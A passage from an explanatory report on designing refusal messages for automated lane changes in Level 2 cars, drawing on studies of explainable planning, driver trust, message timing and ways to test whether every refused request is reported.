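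"No gap found" is a more accurate message than "no gap", because a planner that finds no plan can't always determine whether one exists. *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (2026) warns that explanations can be wrong as a result. Autoware's lane change module, for example, searches under a strict time limit, so it could miss a path that exists.

### Reasons a driver can use

*Explainability Framework for Policy-Aware Autonomous Agents* (2026) quotes the psychologist Hilton as saying that every "why" question has "an implicit *rather than* built into it". Software often has to guess which alternative the person had in mind, but not after a lane-change request, because the driver has just used the indicator to show which manoeuvre they expected.

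The reason also has to be at the right level of detail. A formal proof that a task is unsolvable is "not very satisfying" as an explanation, according to *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (2021). *Why Couldn't You do that?* (Sreedharan, Srivastava and colleagues, 2019) instead looks for the simplest description of the task in which it is still impossible, then names the first necessary step that fails. If four people ask for one taxi, the software could reply that the taxi can't hold more than two passengers.

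To reach an exit two lanes away, the car must first get into the middle lane. If traffic blocks that lane change, "Can't reach the middle lane: traffic" is more useful than "Can't reach the exit". Naming the step that failed would also help when the adjacent lane is empty but too little road is left for the next lane change. *Explainable Planning* (2017) makes a similar distinction, noting that an unmet condition is straightforward to explain but a move that leads to a dead end later is harder to explain.

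A short list of messages could cover most refusals.

| Stored reason | Message | What the driver can do |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle beside or approaching | "Staying in lane: car behind" | Wait, and check the mirror |
| Road marking | "Staying in lane: solid line" | Wait for the line to end |
| Sensor range too short | "Staying in lane: limited rear view" | Check, then change lanes by hand if it is safe |
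| Too little road | "Staying in lane: junction ahead" | Stay in lane or change the route |
| Setting | "Automatic lane changes are off" | Change lanes by hand, and change the setting later |
| No reason available | "Staying in lane" | Check before steering |

The last row is for planners that learned to drive from data, which may have no failed check to report. The sensor message is the riskiest because it suggests the driver could change lanes by hand. If the planner has found both a short sensor range and an approaching vehicle, it should always report the vehicle, even if the sensors come first in the ranking of smallest changes.

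### A life cycle for every request

The driver also needs to know the request's current status at all times. It can be in one of six states, in addition to successful completion and cancellation by the driver.

| State | Begins when | Signal to the driver |
|---|---|---|
| Received | The driver signals | Outline of an arrow on the display |
| Waiting | A check fails, but the cause may clear | Name of the cause |
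| Under way | The car starts to move across | Solid arrow |
| Refused | The cause will not clear in the time allowed | Message and a quiet tone |
| Lapsed | The time allowed runs out | Message and a quiet tone |
| Aborted | The car turns back partway | Urgent tone, and a message about whether the car is still steering |

A request stays "received" or "waiting" until the manoeuvre gets under way, the driver cancels it, or it ends as "refused" or "lapsed". Each of these outcomes has its own signal, so the system never returns to ordinary lane keeping without telling the driver. "Aborted" is slightly broader here than in the UN rules. It applies whether or not the tyre has crossed the line, because a driver who feels the car swing back needs the urgent signal in either case.

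Software outside the planner should track the state of each request, because a planner like Autoware's keeps no record of a failed attempt. This software could also start a timer when the driver moves the lever and display "Staying in lane" if the planner does not respond within a second. The timer would catch requests that never reach the planner, such as those from the Tesla owner whose profile had lane changes switched off.

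### One blocked lane change

The earlier motorway example, in which a fast car is 65 m behind when the driver signals to overtake, shows how the messages could work.

| Time | Gap | State | Display | Other signals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 65 m | Received | Arrow outline | Usual click of the indicator |
| 0.5 s | 61 m | Waiting | "Waiting: car behind" | Amber light in the left mirror |
| 3 s | 40 m | Waiting | No change | Mirror light stays on |
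| 7 s | 7 m | Lapsed | "Staying in lane: car passing" | Quiet tone; indicator goes off |
| 9 s | Car has passed | No request | Small arrow: lane change available | Mirror light goes off |

The driver learns about the fast car two and a half seconds before they could expect any movement. The mirror light also draws their eyes to where they can check the message themselves, and the study by Woide and colleagues suggests that being able to check matters.

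The request lapses at seven seconds, the normal limit under Regulation 171. That is a little unreasonable here, because the lane will be clear two seconds later. Where national traffic rules allow a longer wait, the planner could keep the request open and display "Changing lanes" at nine seconds. Near an exit, the wait should end early enough for the driver to change lanes by hand.

If the driver starts to steer left at six seconds despite the message, the car should sound its most urgent warning. It could also resist the steering, but drivers in George and colleagues' simulator study often associated resistance to their inputs with having less control.

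### Saying what the car is doing, and why

The messages say both what the car is doing and why. This design is based on an experiment on automatic braking. In *Why did my car just do that?*, Koo, Kwac and colleagues (2014) had 64 students drive a simulator that braked by itself for obstacles. Some students heard a "how" message ("Car is braking"), some heard a "why" message ("Obstacle ahead"), some heard both in one sentence, and some heard nothing.

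Drivers who heard only the "how" message, "Car is braking", drove worst. They ran over the edge of the road 2.81 times on average, compared with 1.06 times for drivers who also heard the reason. Koo and colleagues suggest that the "how" message encouraged drivers to leave everything to the car, even the steering. Drivers accepted the system more when they heard a reason, but hearing both made them feel worse, probably because it was too much to take in.

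The "why" message by itself was the most popular, but it made no difference to how often drivers ran off the edge of the road. That was the only one of six driving measures that differed between the groups, so the difference may be partly due to chance.

The "how" part of a message, which describes what the car is doing, is arguably more valuable for a refusal than it was in the experiment. Those drivers could feel the car braking, so "Car is braking" added little. A driver whose request has failed can't feel that the car will stay in its lane. "Car behind" alone wouldn't make this clear, because the driver's car might still be about to pull out. "Staying in lane: car behind" gives both the action and the reason in five words.

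A refusal message should give only the most important cause. In *X-Blocks*, Zadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) draw on earlier research to recommend this for a car's explanations, because explanations during or just before an action are mentally demanding. They also found that explanations people had written for a large collection of driving scenes reuse a small number of sentence patterns. A fixed set of short messages should therefore sound natural enough.

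### Timing and the choice of signal

Explanations seem to work better when they come before the car acts. In *Look who's talking now*, Du, Haspiel and colleagues tested 32 people in a simulated car that explained its actions beforehand, explained them afterwards, asked for permission or gave no explanation. People trusted and preferred the car more when it explained beforehand, but their anxiety and mental workload did not differ. Lionel Robert, one of the researchers, says in University of Michigan's *How can autonomous cars best communicate with drivers* that explanations build trust "only if they are given before the car takes actions".

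When the car refuses a manoeuvre, there is no action for the message to precede. The nearest equivalent is the moment when the driver expects the car to move, about three seconds after the signal, so a message at half a second is early and one at five seconds is late. This timing is an extrapolation, because the car in the experiment drove itself entirely and its passengers had requested nothing.

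A message on the instrument panel also takes the driver's eyes off the road. Wald (2024), in *Multimodal Feedback for Passengers of Automated Driving Vehicles*, tested an additional signal in three motorway studies with 143 people. The car tilted its body slightly to announce what it was about to do, along with giving visual and auditory signals. The tilting helped people during partial automation, when they had to monitor the car, but they found it distracting when the car took over completely and they were busy with something else.

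A slight tilt could mark the start of a lane change, but it would be a poor way to report a refusal. The driver would have to notice that the car had not tilted, which is no better than having to notice that it had not changed lanes. Wald also found that people rated the movements as less meaningful after learning about and feeling them, although they still found the car more predictable with them.

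### Conduct-by-Wire

More than fifteen years ago, a German project called Conduct-by-Wire began designing for drivers who command manoeuvres. The driver chose a manoeuvre, such as a lane change, and set values such as the speed. The car then did the steering, accelerating and braking. Requesting a lane change in a Level 2 car today works much like this.

*How to conduct a car?* (Kauer, Schreiber and Bruder, 2010) uses flowcharts to design the interaction. Its example, the command "Lane Change right", covers both how the car behaves and what it displays. Flowcharts help designers find dropped requests because they have to draw an arrow out of every decision and can see if the "no" branch from "Is there a gap?" leads nowhere.

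In the first version of the interface, drivers entered commands on a touch screen mounted on the steering wheel. *Touch Screen Maneuver Approval Mechanisms for Highly Automated Vehicles* (Walch, Baumann and colleagues, 2017) reports that, in an evaluation, drivers looked at this screen longer and more often than at ordinary controls. The next version, pieDrive, moved the picture to a head-up display and the input to a touchpad on the armrest. The display arranged the manoeuvres in a semicircle by direction, and the driver chose one by dragging a finger towards it. Reducing glances at a touch screen is also a reason to show a refusal message in the mirror or on the windscreen.

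Walch and colleagues also tested whether people like deciding on manoeuvres for a car to carry out. Their simulated car's sensors did not reach far enough for it to overtake by itself, so it displayed the parts of the road they couldn't cover and prompted the driver to check those parts and approve the manoeuvre. After 79% of the drives, the 18 participants said they would not have preferred to do the manoeuvre by hand.

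When the car lacks the sensor range for a manoeuvre, it could ask the driver to approve it instead of refusing, but this also moves the risk to the driver. Twice in 162 drives, a participant approved an overtake that ended in a head-on collision. Participants made no such mistakes in the version that asked for a second confirmation, though with so few drives that may have been luck. They were also playing a quiz on a tablet, which a Level 2 driver must not do. Regulation 171 currently rules out asking the driver in this way, because it requires the car's own sensors to cover the distance.

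### What people want after giving a command

People who guide driverless vehicles from a control room also give an order and wait to see what the vehicle does. Tener and Lanir (2025), in *Guiding, not Driving*, designed a tablet interface for them with commands such as "Bypass from Left". They tested it with 14 people who had operated or helped develop remotely controlled vehicles. The interface showed red alerts for problems, yellow notices for progress and green notices for success.

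The participants wanted to know what a command would do before relying on it. "Progress Slowly" confused several of them because they could not tell whether the vehicle would move a fixed distance or keep creeping. They also wanted to see how "Reroute" would change the route and arrival time. A display of the car's planned path could meet a similar need for a driver who requests a lane change.

Notices at the edge of the screen were easy to miss because participants mostly watched the video of the road. Eleven of the 14 also did not understand that a red, transparent wall in front of the vehicle meant it had stopped. These participants were experts sitting at a desk, so a carmaker should not assume that drivers on a motorway will understand a new icon.

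Tener and Lanir's prototype was a series of still screens and mostly left out error handling, so their study provides little evidence about how operators react when a vehicle refuses. They suggest that an operator should be able to overrule a vehicle that stops because of a rule, as when an animal blocks the lane and a solid line forbids driving around it, but not one that stops for a wall. A Level 2 driver can physically overrule either refusal, so the message has to make clear whether the manoeuvre is against a rule or physically impossible.

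### The case for fewer messages

More messages could easily make things worse. Drivers who hear too many minor alerts may start to ignore them all, a problem known as alarm fatigue. *Design requirements for car-to-driver interaction in the context of semi-autonomous driving* reports four experiments on messages from cars to drivers, which found that too much information overwhelmed people. Koo and colleagues add that giving several alerts at once makes mistimed or wrong ones more likely.

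Reporting each refusal is unlikely to overwhelm drivers. The driver in the earlier example, with six refusals in a month, would get only six messages, each about a manoeuvre they had just requested. Drivers could get too many messages if the system reported every failed check, since a planner may repeat its checks 40 times for one request.

Sensor errors make this worse. Suppose the lane is clear but 5% of checks fail at random. The chance of at least one false refusal in 40 checks is

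1 − 0.95⁴⁰ ≈ 87%

If the car reports a refusal only after five failures in a row, the chance of a false report falls to roughly one in 90,000. The benefit would be much smaller in practice because real errors tend to last longer than a single check, but a half-second delay should still remove most of the flicker. In the motorway example, the driver loses about 4 m of the gap during that delay.

Gaps in real traffic can open and close more slowly than that. Until the request ends, the display can stay on "Waiting" and change only the name of the cause, with no sound.

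The urgency of a sound should also match the danger. The carmaker can meet the UN rules with a quiet tone for a refusal, and keep an urgent tone for an aborted manoeuvre or for a driver who is steering towards another vehicle.

A car can also prevent some refusals by showing people which manoeuvres they can currently request. Detjen and colleagues propose highlighting these on the windscreen. The small arrow at the end of the motorway example is a more discreet way to show this.

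Longer explanations can wait until the driver asks for them. *Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making in Multi-Agent Systems* (2023) gives sample dialogues in which a driving planner answers questions such as "Why aren't you going straight?" and then "Any other reasons?" Super Cruise already has a button that drivers can press for reasons, but pressing it can also switch the system off, so a separate control or a voice command would be better.

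The driver probably doesn't need a full conversation about a refusal. Fouilhé and colleagues had 131 people plan a family's afternoon, using either a chat interface or fixed questions and answers. People found the chat more helpful, but the two groups scored about the same, 20.8 against 20.5 out of 27. Half of the chats ended after one question and one answer. The participants had 15 minutes and no traffic to watch, so drivers would have even less use for a long exchange.

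### What rests on experiments

The experiments support giving a reason, giving it early and not relying on the instrument panel alone. But they tested explanations of things the car did, and people may respond differently to an explanation of something it did not do. The firefighting game, in which a robot declined to help, is closer to a refusal but involved no driving.

Choosing the reason by the smallest change, tracking each request through its states, waiting half a second before reporting and the exact wording of the messages are all based on argument. The argument for a signal whenever a request ends is the strongest, because without one a driver can't tell a dropped request from a slow one. The half-second delay is the easiest to get wrong, because the right value depends on how noisy a particular car's sensors are.

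### Testing the result

A carmaker can measure the share of refusals that the car reports. A recorder separate from the planner should log each use of the indicator and whether the car changed lanes. Each request must then be classed as completed, cancelled by the driver, refused, lapsed or aborted, and any request that fits none of these was dropped. If the car reports all 300 refusals in a test, the true rate of silent refusals is probably below 1%, because the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval is about 3/300. The test should include cars with lane changes switched off and roads with no other traffic, as well as the easy case of a van alongside.

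The test should measure two delays, one from the driver's signal to the first message about the cause, and one from the planner's final decision to the message that ends the request. The slowest cases matter more than the average, because a car that reports most refusals in half a second but one in twenty after six seconds would have a good average and still leave some drivers steering towards a fast car. Near an exit, the test should measure how much road the driver has left when the message arrives.

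Engineers can also check whether the reason given for a refusal is correct. If the message said a van prevented the lane change, they can delete the van from the recording and run the planner again. If the planner still rejects the lane change, the van was not the cause, or was only part of it. Such errors matter because wrong explanations made people less comfortable relying on the car in the study with 232 participants described earlier.

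Researchers can use the paused-simulator method described earlier to ask drivers, a second or two after the message, what the car will do in the next five seconds. They would need around 50 drivers in each group to have about an 80% chance of detecting a rise in correct answers from 60% without a message to 85% with one. The sessions should include requests that the planner accepts, because otherwise a driver who always answered "stay in its lane" would get full marks.
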